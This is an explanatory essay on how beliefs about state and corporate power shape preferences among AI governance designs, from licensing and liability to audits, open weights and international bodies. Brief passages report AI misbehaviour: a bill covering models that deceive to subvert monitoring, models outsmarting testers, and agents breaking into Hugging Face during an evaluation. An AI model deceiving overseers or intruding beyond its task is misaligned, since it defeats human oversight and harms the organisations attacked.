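# Political beliefs about state and market, and the AI governance people prefer

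## The governance designs and the beliefs people bring to them

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and agreements people use to try to control how artificial intelligence develops and who may use it. Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Recent US state laws and a federal draft roughly define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. People mainly fear two kinds of harm from such models. Catastrophic misuse is mass harm that people cause with AI, for example through cyberattacks or weapons. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and escape correction.

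People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about who should be in charge of it. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban "superintelligence" permanently, while a bill already before the House would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in an emergency, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Each of these is a governance design, meaning an arrangement that determines who may build or release powerful AI and who can stop them. People choose among designs partly based on their institutional prior, which is what they already believe, before considering AI, about how governments, firms or international bodies behave.

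### The designs, and who gains or loses power under each

Under licensing, a developer must have government permission before training or releasing a model. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper by Mark and Scher (2025), calls this "approval regulation" and describes how it could apply before training, before the developer publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), or before customers get access over the internet. Its precedents come from American regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, the Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through stages of testing, and a nuclear operator needs one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to run it.

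As of early December 2026, the clearest example of licensing in Congress is the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a full licensing regime. Licensing moves power from developers to the officials who approve their models. It may also give some power to the biggest developers, who can best afford the paperwork, and people hostile to corporations sometimes dislike licences for that reason.

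A licence can also apply to the company rather than the model. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework that would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to hold a charter from Congress to do business, and to renew it every ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would have to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Unions would gain from this framework but not from the MONITOR Act as Hashim and colleagues describe it.

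The proposals differ in who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill mentioned above, the commerce secretary can. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a plan from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler to have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and to allow release if the government misses its deadline. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft in which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, a requirement that will matter a good deal to people who fear officials. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological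 weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape.

A scheme that is voluntary on paper becomes de facto licensing when developers cannot safely ignore it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

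Liability rules let developers decide whether to release a model, but make them pay for the harm it causes. This gives power to injured people, courts and state attorneys general. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though it would also let the commerce secretary block a release. A long-known weakness of liability alone is that a firm cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth.

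Transparency rules shift less power still. According to Tam's *United States*, California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The public and regulators learn more of what developers know, but nobody gets a veto. How much they learn depends partly on what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act, in the text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), would require developers to report serious incidents to an under secretary of commerce. Its definition of an incident covers loss of control of a model. It also covers a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, even if no one is harmed, provided this shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

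Each of these rules needs a trigger that determines who must follow it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise the trigger in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it was based on the number of computing operations. They argue that OpenAI's small model o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They would rather regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year, which would cover roughly five to ten firms in the United States. This would spare small developers, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model until the firm spent more.

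Private auditing puts a third party between the state and the firm. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have the under secretary license independent organisations to check the largest developers and inspect their models. Under a looser, voluntary White House accord, six signatory companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditing firms gain business and influence, and developers lose some secrecy but deal with a contractor instead of an official.

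The arrangement has known weaknesses. Auditors may come to depend on the companies they audit, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, highlights a provision for yearly Government Accountability Office reports on this problem. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Government testers would face this last problem too.

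With open weights, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the White House science office, defines such a release as making the parameters available for download. Users, small firms, academics and foreign governments benefit. The developer and its government both lose the power to recall the model, so the design is hard to undo. The European Union's AI Act excuses openly released models from certain documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. By contrast, Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices.

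The remaining designs move control to one or more states. A national AGI project is a state-led or state-owned effort to build the most advanced AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The president and the security agencies would gain the most control, and today's laboratories would become the government's contractors or rivals. Secrecy would probably grow. Mark and Scher examine how the state could classify AI research without taking over the laboratories, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model, and they expect constitutional problems over free speech.

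A global agency would set, inspect or enforce limits on advanced AI across borders. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke favourably in 2023 of a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries without a frontier laboratory would gain a say over those that have one, so the loss of control would fall chiefly on the United States and China. Some people in the industry support a step in this direction. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Their request falls well short of an inspectorate.

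A shared laboratory is a facility that several states run jointly to do frontier research, often compared to CERN, the European particle physics centre. In its mild form, it works alongside private companies and takes little from anybody. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a drastic form in 2023, a multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such development everywhere else, so every private frontier laboratory would lose its core business.

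### Four commitments that do not make one line

Most of these disputes stem from four commitments. People who distrust the state expect officials to abuse power, protect favoured firms or do the job badly. Those who distrust corporations expect companies to cut corners on safety and turn wealth into political control. People with strong national loyalty care which country leads and see foreign control as a harm in itself. Internationalists are willing to solve common problems jointly even if their country must give up some sovereignty.

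These designs don't sort well into right and left, with the first and third on one side, because distrust of the state and distrust of corporations are separate beliefs, and many people hold both. Someone can also distrust Washington and distrust the United Nations more. The Republican senator Josh Hawley attacks "Big Tech" and in 2025 joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in a bill that would force the most powerful developers to submit models for federal testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill requiring safety plans from large developers. A Republican White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

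*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers measure the effect of each feature. Left-right position did not shape which regulatory designs people preferred, but people with internationalist attitudes leaned more towards international rules. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the result may not apply to disputes over frontier laboratories, where parties and presidents have taken sides.

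### A worked example, with invented numbers

In this example, whose numbers are all made up, a man who distrusts the state is choosing between an open market in AI and a licensing regime. He worries about a catastrophic accident, in which he includes misuse by outsiders, and about abuse by whoever ends up holding power. For simplicity, he treats the two outcomes as equally bad and adds their probabilities.

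He thinks the open market carries a 5% chance of an accident and a 1% chance of abuse. Licensing would cut the chance of an accident to 3%, but he thinks a government with that much control over AI has a 6% chance of abusing it. The total risk is 6% under the market and 9% under licensing, so he prefers the market. Then he hears arguments that AI is more dangerous than he thought, and raises both accident figures in proportion.

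| Accident risk compared with his first estimate | Open market | Licensing | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | 5 + 1 = 6% | 3 + 6 = 9% | Market |
| Doubled | 10 + 1 = 11% | 6 + 6 = 12% | Market |
| 2.5 times | 12.5 + 1 = 13.5% | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5% | Indifferent |
| Tripled | 15 + 1 = 16% | 9 + 6 = 15% | Licensing |

By his first estimate, licensing adds 5 points of abuse and prevents 2 points of accident, so he would support it only if he came to believe AI was more than 2.5 times as dangerous as he first thought. He can therefore accept that AI is twice as dangerous and still consistently oppose the licence, so his opposition doesn't prove that he ignores the evidence.

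Now take a woman who distrusts firms. She accepts the same accident figures, 5% for an open market and 3% for licensing, but reverses the abuse figures. She sees a 6% chance that companies in an open market abuse their power and a 1% chance that a licensing agency does. The market's total is 11% and licensing's is 4%. If the accident risk doubles, the totals are 16% and 7%, and if it triples they are 21% and 10%. She never switches, because a higher accident risk only widens the gap. She could change her mind if she came to think that the large companies would capture the agency and run it for themselves. At the original accident figures, licensing would lose its advantage once she put its chance of abuse above 8%.

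News about accident risk can therefore test the man's commitment but not the woman's, because it conflicts with his prior beliefs and fits hers. Her support for a licence after reading a frightening report is weak evidence that the report persuaded her.

Suppose instead that she must choose between a few licensed companies and open weights, and that she fears those companies as much as the man fears the government. She might then write down the same numbers he did, 3 + 6 against 5 + 1, and also defend open release.

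### Weighing and fitting

In the example, the man is weighing, which is a legitimate use of his prior. The prior sets how bad he thinks each holder of power would be, and his accident figures come from evidence about AI. He would be fitting if his dislike of a remedy also changed the accident figures. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence would lead him to triple those figures. He sees that this would commit him to a licence, which he can't accept, so he only doubles them, which leaves the market ahead by 11% to 12%. Psychologists call this solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy it seems to call for. Fitting can also happen in the other direction, when someone who already wanted to break up the technology companies finds every warning about AI convincing.

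Another person might read the same evidence, honestly judge that it justifies only a doubling, and give the same answer, so the answer alone may not show whether politics shaped it. A low accident estimate from someone with strong political views doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who distrusts companies may discount a chief executive's warning because they think alarm is good publicity, which is ordinary caution about a source. The test is whether their estimate of the danger changes when only the proposed remedy changes.

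An experiment can check this. Researchers could give everyone the same evidence about accidents, pair it with a licence for a random half and with a remedy the participants like for the other half, and then ask how likely an accident is. People who weigh should give the same estimate whichever remedy they are shown. Researchers could also ask people in advance how high the accident risk would have to be before they accepted a licence. If the man says 2.5 times, later agrees that the risk has tripled, and then says his threshold was really four, he is fitting, unless he has learned something new about the government in the meantime.

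Outside the laboratory, consistency across topics is probably the best available sign that someone is weighing the risks of AI against the risks of government control. A politician who calls catastrophic risk far-fetched when discussing a domestic licence, but urgent when discussing Chinese models, is using two estimates of the accident risk for one technology. He may believe that Chinese developers are more careless, but he should then argue for that. Changes of government also provide evidence, because a person who weighs both risks should like a federal licence less when officials he distrusts take office, while his estimate of the accident risk should stay the same.

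Ordinary surveys mostly cannot show whether people's fears about AI shape their views on regulation or the reverse. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation, as we would expect if people weigh risks against benefits. But the researchers randomised the proposals, not the respondents' fears, so people who already disliked regulation may have reported less fear for that reason.

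## The libertarian and techno-optimist case: the state is the greater danger

The man in the worked example saw a 6% chance that a government with licensing power over AI would abuse it. Libertarians have several reasons for a figure that high. They expect officials to refuse too many models and licences to protect the largest companies from competition. Because people write and speak with AI, they also think the power to approve it would become power over what people say. Their worst case is that the government would keep the most advanced AI for itself.

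### Fear of the state and fear of lost progress

Techno-optimists oppose many of the same rules, but mainly because they fear losing what AI could do for people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder. His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold a new technology back until someone shows it is safe. He also lists statism, so he agrees with libertarians on a good deal.

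Adam Thierer, an analyst who has worked at the free-market R Street Institute, argues in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) for letting people try new technologies by default. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes an AI policy based on this idea, in which the government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself, for example through voluntary standards.

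Fear of officials abusing their power and fear of delay can lead people to cast the same vote, but different things would change their minds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an optimist who trusts officials accepts the libertarian's accident risks, 5% for the open market and 3% for licensing, and sees a 1% chance of abuse under either. He also thinks the delay from licensing would do as much harm as 5 extra points of catastrophe risk, because cures and growth would come late or never. His totals are 3 + 1 + 5 = 9 points for licensing and 5 + 1 = 6 for the market, the same as the libertarian's. A regulator that caused no delay would lower the optimist's licensing total to 4 and win his support. The libertarian's total would stay at 9, because speed doesn't stop officials from abusing their power, and he would want courts and narrow statutes instead. The Gottheimer and Lawler plan,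 which lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, therefore addresses the optimist's concern much better than the libertarian's.

Both groups can point to nuclear energy. Winter and Bullock, who disagree with Thierer, grant that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they add that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. A transformative AI system would probably have large military uses, so they think support for a hands-off policy usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become that capable. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no new law at all, but it doesn't show that licensing is the right law, and Winter and Bullock don't want licensing yet. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise and information now, and to regulate if the danger becomes clear.

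### Why they expect a licence to go wrong

Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that drug regulators err towards refusal. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect headlines and hearings. If she holds back a good one, the people who die without it mostly never learn that it could have saved them, so refusing is safer for her career. An AI licensing official would have similar incentives. However, her caution is a mistake only if wrongly releasing a model does not do much more harm than wrongly delaying one, and releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people might do far more. People who expect only moderate harm from AI will find the Friedmans' argument more convincing than people who expect catastrophes.

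Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could vet AI models well even with good incentives. Some Trump officials had suggested treating the models like new drugs. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) replies that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model's behaviour depends on an almost endless range of inputs. Developers still can't eliminate hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), so he thinks a government certificate would give a false sense of security. Hallucinations are a weak example, though, because a regulator could test for a few dangerous abilities without promising that a model never errs. Lyons's own account shows that such tests can work, since he praises Anthropic for finding, through in-house testing, that its Mythos model could exploit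 security flaws across the digital economy, and for withholding it from the public.

His economic objection is stronger. Established companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can bear the cost of approval more easily than startups can, and licensing would push the remaining firms towards similar products. Lyons notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. He accepts that Altman's concern about safety is sincere, but economists have long known that companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out.

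A common reply is that small developers can be exempted. A committee analysis for the California Assembly defended SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, partly by noting that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Such an exemption spares most startups for a while, but it doesn't help those that have raised enough money to challenge the leaders, which are the competitors incumbents would most like to stop.

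*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that the danger of capture is wider than this. Technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep rivals out, Ball writes, but AI threatens doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who are among the most powerful interest groups in America. A single regulator would give them one place to ask for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly. He also expects Congress to underfund the regulator, as it did the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. That bureau still used outdated computers, even though both parties often supported the controls.

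Free-market writers disagree about what to use instead of a licence. Lyons relies on companies' reputations and on lawsuits, which he expects to produce industry standards case by case. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that the government should keep the voluntary agreements under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, favours sector-by-sector oversight by existing agencies, arguing that a model that reads medical scans and one that writes social media posts raise different problems.

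Ball rejects lawsuits as the main tool, at least for harm that customers cause by misusing a model. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become a similar foundation for everything else. He also objects that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, and that about half of the money in American injury cases goes to lawyers and other costs. Without lawsuits, libertarians still need a way to make developers care about the worst cases, which his own proposal tries to provide.

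Events in 2026 strengthened the argument about speech. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) recounts how two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published that autumn, explains that the executive branch can declare a model dangerous without publishing its reasons or meeting any set threshold, so a company has nothing to challenge in court. Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato article warns that a president could use this power against a model he considers "too woke", and notes that the Federal Trade Commission already intends to treat some ideological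 bias as a deceptive practice.

This is mostly an argument against government power that isn't set out in law, and a narrow law could reduce that danger. *Guide to SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines California's governor trying to use the bill to shut down Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, over a misleading image. The attorney general has to remind him that the bill covers only catastrophic harm. Anthropic's draft would go further by making the government persuade a judge before it halts a model. Someone who fears censorship therefore has a reason to prefer such a law to the informal pressure of 2026, and the Cato article calls for limits on the government as urgently as for limits on AI.

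Libertarians can answer that narrow laws grow broader over time. During the fight over SB 1047, Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that a new regulator would look for more to regulate. People's views of this prediction will depend on how they think other agencies have behaved. The warning also applies to Winter and Bullock's plan, because a government that has built the capacity to regulate AI might use it sooner than they would like.

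Ball considers a state monopoly on advanced AI the ultimate dystopia. He expects national security officials, once they understand what these models can do, to try to keep them from the public. He thinks this would give the government an unprecedented tool for tyranny and deny everyone else the scientific and economic benefits. There is good reason to fear tyranny, because rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, and a government that could hand their work to AI systems would depend on them less. A single company with the same systems would be dangerous for similar reasons, so some on the right look for a check on both.

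### Open weights as a check on both

Published weights can be that check, because neither a president nor the developer can take them back. A company that dislikes its supplier's prices or politics can run an open model on its own machines instead. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* adds that any firm with servers can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

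Libertarians value open weights because nobody can withdraw them. The objection is that nobody can withdraw them from criminals either. Ball accepts the technical part of this objection. He writes that people who have the weights can strip out the safeguards, often with little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor how they use the model. If a model turns out a month after release to be good at designing pathogens, a company that sells access over the internet can cut it off, while a company that published the weights can only warn people. Any safeguard that restored the power to recall a model would remove the feature libertarians value.

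In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risk, but he said this could change with the next generation. He seems right to treat the answer as changeable, since it depends on what a given model can do and on whether defenders, such as the companies that fix software flaws, have had time to prepare.

Writers at the Manhattan Institute propose a compromise in which the leading laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against Chinese theft. In exchange, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation. The writers admit that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

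Their plan deals with the problem of recall by having an evaluator decide before release, when a model can still be blocked. This power over open models is some of what libertarians wanted to avoid, though the evaluator would be private. Open models are also a limited check on a government that has better closed ones.

Many of the models that would protect American users from their own government come from companies that must obey the Chinese government. The Manhattan Institute's writers say Chinese laboratories are now the global default for open-weight AI. They cite tests showing that these models are much easier to manipulate than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. A libertarian could accept these risks to avoid depending on any one government. American open models would be a better option, but a licensing regime that made them impossible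 would leave him with the Chinese ones.

### Dean Ball's break with the camp

Ball shares almost all of these fears and still wants a law against catastrophic misuse. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination and pricing, taxes meant to protect jobs, and any pause in development. He also doubts that AI itself will try to kill or enslave people. But models that could help criminals attack hospitals, banks and power plants had already appeared by then, and he expected biological weapons to become a problem soon.

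He wants the state to act on this partly because catastrophes are terrible. He also argues that defence is one of the main reasons to have a state, so even a minimal one must deal with them. Finally, he thinks liability rules are too weak. Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, could not pay for $5 trillion of damage from an attack that used its model, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing one.

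Ball thinks his fourth reason may be the most important. The national security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians say, so people who distrust the state should write the limits on its role before it acts. He says most libertarians have instead denied or played down the risk, which at best delays the agencies' involvement a little.

The fourth reason changes the result of the worked example, even if the man's distrust stays the same. He gave the open market a 1% chance of abuse because he assumed it would stay open. Suppose he now thinks there is an even chance that the government will panic and seize control, and a 10% chance that it would abuse that control if it did. The market's chance of abuse becomes half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. Adding the 5% accident risk gives 10.5%, against 9% for licensing, so he switches. A libertarian could reply that licensing itself makes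 a seizure easier, because it gives officials staff, files and some legal authority. Whether Ball is right depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

A commenter on Ball's essay made a version of this reply, arguing that review before any disaster would invite the capture by security agencies that Ball fears, and that investors and insurers already reward labs that seem safe.

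Ball's charge of denial fits some of the camp better than others. Lyons calls the risks posed by powerful AI real. The Cato article accepts that models can now carry out advanced cyberattacks, and that some have outsmarted the people testing them. These writers mainly dispute the remedy. Their prior beliefs about the state can legitimately shape that judgment, as long as they don't lower their estimate of the danger whenever someone proposes a licence. Lyons comes closest to Ball's charge when he says Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that self-policing works, since one careful company's conduct doesn't show what a careless company would do.

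Ball was once more dismissive. In an email that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he described SB 1047's provisions on models that commit crimes on their own or "escape" from data centres as "science fiction, codified in law". In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he objected that a new state regulator could widen its own reach, and that the bill would make it effectively impossible to release near-frontier models openly. Developers would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that their models were safe, or else keep the ability to monitor users and shut the models down.

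Part of this dispute was about timing. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, written by a supporter of the bill, answered Ball's early criticisms at length. After the Senate passed the bill, Ball agreed that no existing model would be unlawful but said future ones near the frontier would be. The Assembly committee later said the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers themselves controlled, and that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. If the committee was right, the later text addressed two of his main complaints.

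After the governor vetoed the bill, Ball said on a Lawfare podcast that requiring companies to be open about their safety plans was a good idea. His 2025 paper went much further and proposed a new system of oversight for frontier companies. It also supported lawsuits against a developer whose model escapes during testing and defrauds people, the kind of event he had called science fiction a year earlier. He then worked in the White House, where he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan.

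His estimate of the danger rose as models improved while his distrust of the state stayed the same, as we would expect from someone weighing the two. But the 2026 essay defines catastrophic risk as human misuse, which leaves an awkward gap in his position. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and no outside criminal had told them to. His arguments about damage that no company could pay for, and about security agencies that will act anyway, seem to apply to such events too.

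### Private bodies between the state and the laboratories

Ball's solution is to put private organisations between officials and developers. He took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that licensed private regulators compete for the companies they regulate. Under Ball's version, a legislature would create a commission to license several of these organisations. Each would publish its own safety standards, and a developer could choose to join one and accept yearly audits.

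A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or failed to meet the standards. The commission would audit the private bodies and could revoke their licences.

The danger is that companies would all choose the most lenient private body. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revokes a body's licence, every company it certified loses its legal protection, including companies that did nothing wrong. This gives each company a reason to avoid a lax body. He also suggests limiting how many of a body's staff may come from the industry and making some of them sell their shares.

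Joining is voluntary and nobody needs permission to release a model, which addresses the fear of being refused permission. The design may also help smaller companies, because a new body could specialise in auditing startups or open models. Ball tries to address the fear about speech by limiting the commission to physical harm and property damage, and by denying it broad rule-making power.

However, the president would appoint some of the commission's members. A president who wanted leverage over several companies could threaten the licence of the body that certifies them all. Requiring officials to prove misconduct to a judge first would reduce this risk.

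The proposal does less to address Ball's greatest fear. A private auditor can't stop the government from using existing export controls or security laws, as it did in June 2026. At most, officials who trust the auditors might feel less need to intervene, and companies might have an ally when they object. Ball calls this mediating between the two sides, drawing on Cowen's phrase about giving governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". It is uncertain whether a security agency would be satisfied with only the feeling of control.

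Safety advocates have reason to object from the other side, because a developer that declines to join faces no audit. Protection from lawsuits also gives companies the least incentive to join when the potential damage is largest, since by Ball's third reason a company already has little to fear from a $5 trillion lawsuit it could never pay. It would join for protection from ordinary lawsuits, and a small company with few assets might not bother. Ball does allow that legislators could withdraw the protection above some level of damage, such as $500 million, which would leave a company liable for the worst disasters it could still afford to pay for.

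California has enacted part of the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the bill first offered civil immunity for AI models that a private body had certified, much as Ball proposed. The version the governor signed in September 2026 contains no immunity. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law therefore gives officials no power that should trouble a libertarian, but it also gives developers little reason to take part unless customers or insurers demand audits or another law requires them.

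It does address one weakness of private oversight by barring fees that depend on the result, though an auditor may still accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses. Independence is difficult even without result-based fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR, a group that evaluates AI models, about $400,000 in free computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Ball advises METR, which shows how small this field still is.

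Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a related design, a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea. Anyone who shares Lyons's suspicion of rules that incumbents request has reason to be wary of it, and some reason to prefer Ball's competing bodies to a single one. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

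The November 2026 elections may force the camp to choose. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. He wants strong safety rules and sees the veto as a serious obstacle. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees it as an opportunity because the president will sign only a light bill. In May he had defended the voluntary system, but by November he was arguing for a light-touch law that deals with the core concerns.

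## The progressive case: corporate power is the greater danger

When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, Lyons saw this as a sign that companies can police themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, drew the opposite lesson. The institute is an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. According to the press summaries in its *Related Press*, Khlaaf called the announcement "a marketing post" and said Anthropic had left out details needed to verify its claims, while the limited release kept independent experts from evaluating them.

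Much of her complaint would stand even if Anthropic's claims about Mythos were true. The company alone decided what counted as too dangerous, who could have the model and who could check its claims. Progressives think a few companies now make most such decisions about AI, and they expect those companies to put profit first.

### Why so few companies hold the power

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) dates the concentration to about 2012, when researchers were finding that they could greatly improve existing methods just by using more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had more of both than anyone else, as well as the money to hire the researchers and the products through which to sell the results. Newcomers had to get these resources from them. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic, so the laboratories that seemed likely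 to upset the market in 2023 had not changed the list of main players much by 2025.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, made a general version of this argument as a law student. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), she argued that low prices can hide a monopoly when one company owns the infrastructure that its competitors depend on. While she was chair, the commission's staff studied the deals between cloud companies and AI laboratories. Their January 2025 report described contracts that required a laboratory to spend much of its investor's money on that investor's cloud service.

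Progressives expect that if these companies write the safety rules, the rules will further protect them from competition. A standard that the leading laboratories draft will probably require what they already do, such as employing large testing teams, and smaller rivals would have to match it. Lyons fears that licensing would have the same effect, but he blames the licence itself. Progressives think the same companies would dominate without a licence, so removing regulation wouldn't restore competition.

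The evidence is mixed on whether depending on other companies' computers keeps an AI laboratory from growing. Brennan and colleagues put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion in 2025, and Ball put it at $800 billion a year later, even though it depends on such computers. But Anthropic grew with investment from two of the technology giants, which few newcomers can get.

The AI Now report's June 2025 claim that the AI industry was a bubble, with no profitable uses even on the horizon, has aged badly. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders's office valued half the stock of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion. Prices are also high in a bubble, so this doesn't refute the report, but it does show that investors had grown more confident. The report says its case holds whether or not the technology works well. That seems right for the harms it mainly discusses, since an employer can use a bad algorithm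 to fire people.

### What progressives would do about it

Antitrust law could separate businesses that now share an owner. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, draws on the rules that governments have long applied to railways and utilities. A cloud company might have to serve every AI developer on equal terms, or be barred from owning one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose most from such rules, and startups that rent computing power from them would gain.

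But the courts are slow and don't always agree with the government. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI had brought new competition. The AI Now Institute's staff thought he had misread the AI market. Two months after that ruling, the Federal Trade Commission lost its monopoly case against Meta.

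More competition could also make AI more dangerous. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the AI Now report, described the industry in September 2026 as an unregulated sector in a "race to the bottom". Five racing companies may be no safer than two, and if they agreed to slow down, they might break antitrust law. Antitrust enforcement therefore needs to be combined with a safety regulator.

Liability appeals to progressives because juries would decide what counts as careless, and a company can't lobby a jury as it can lobby an agency. Giving juries that decision is what puts Ball off. The cost would fall on developers and on the businesses that use their models.

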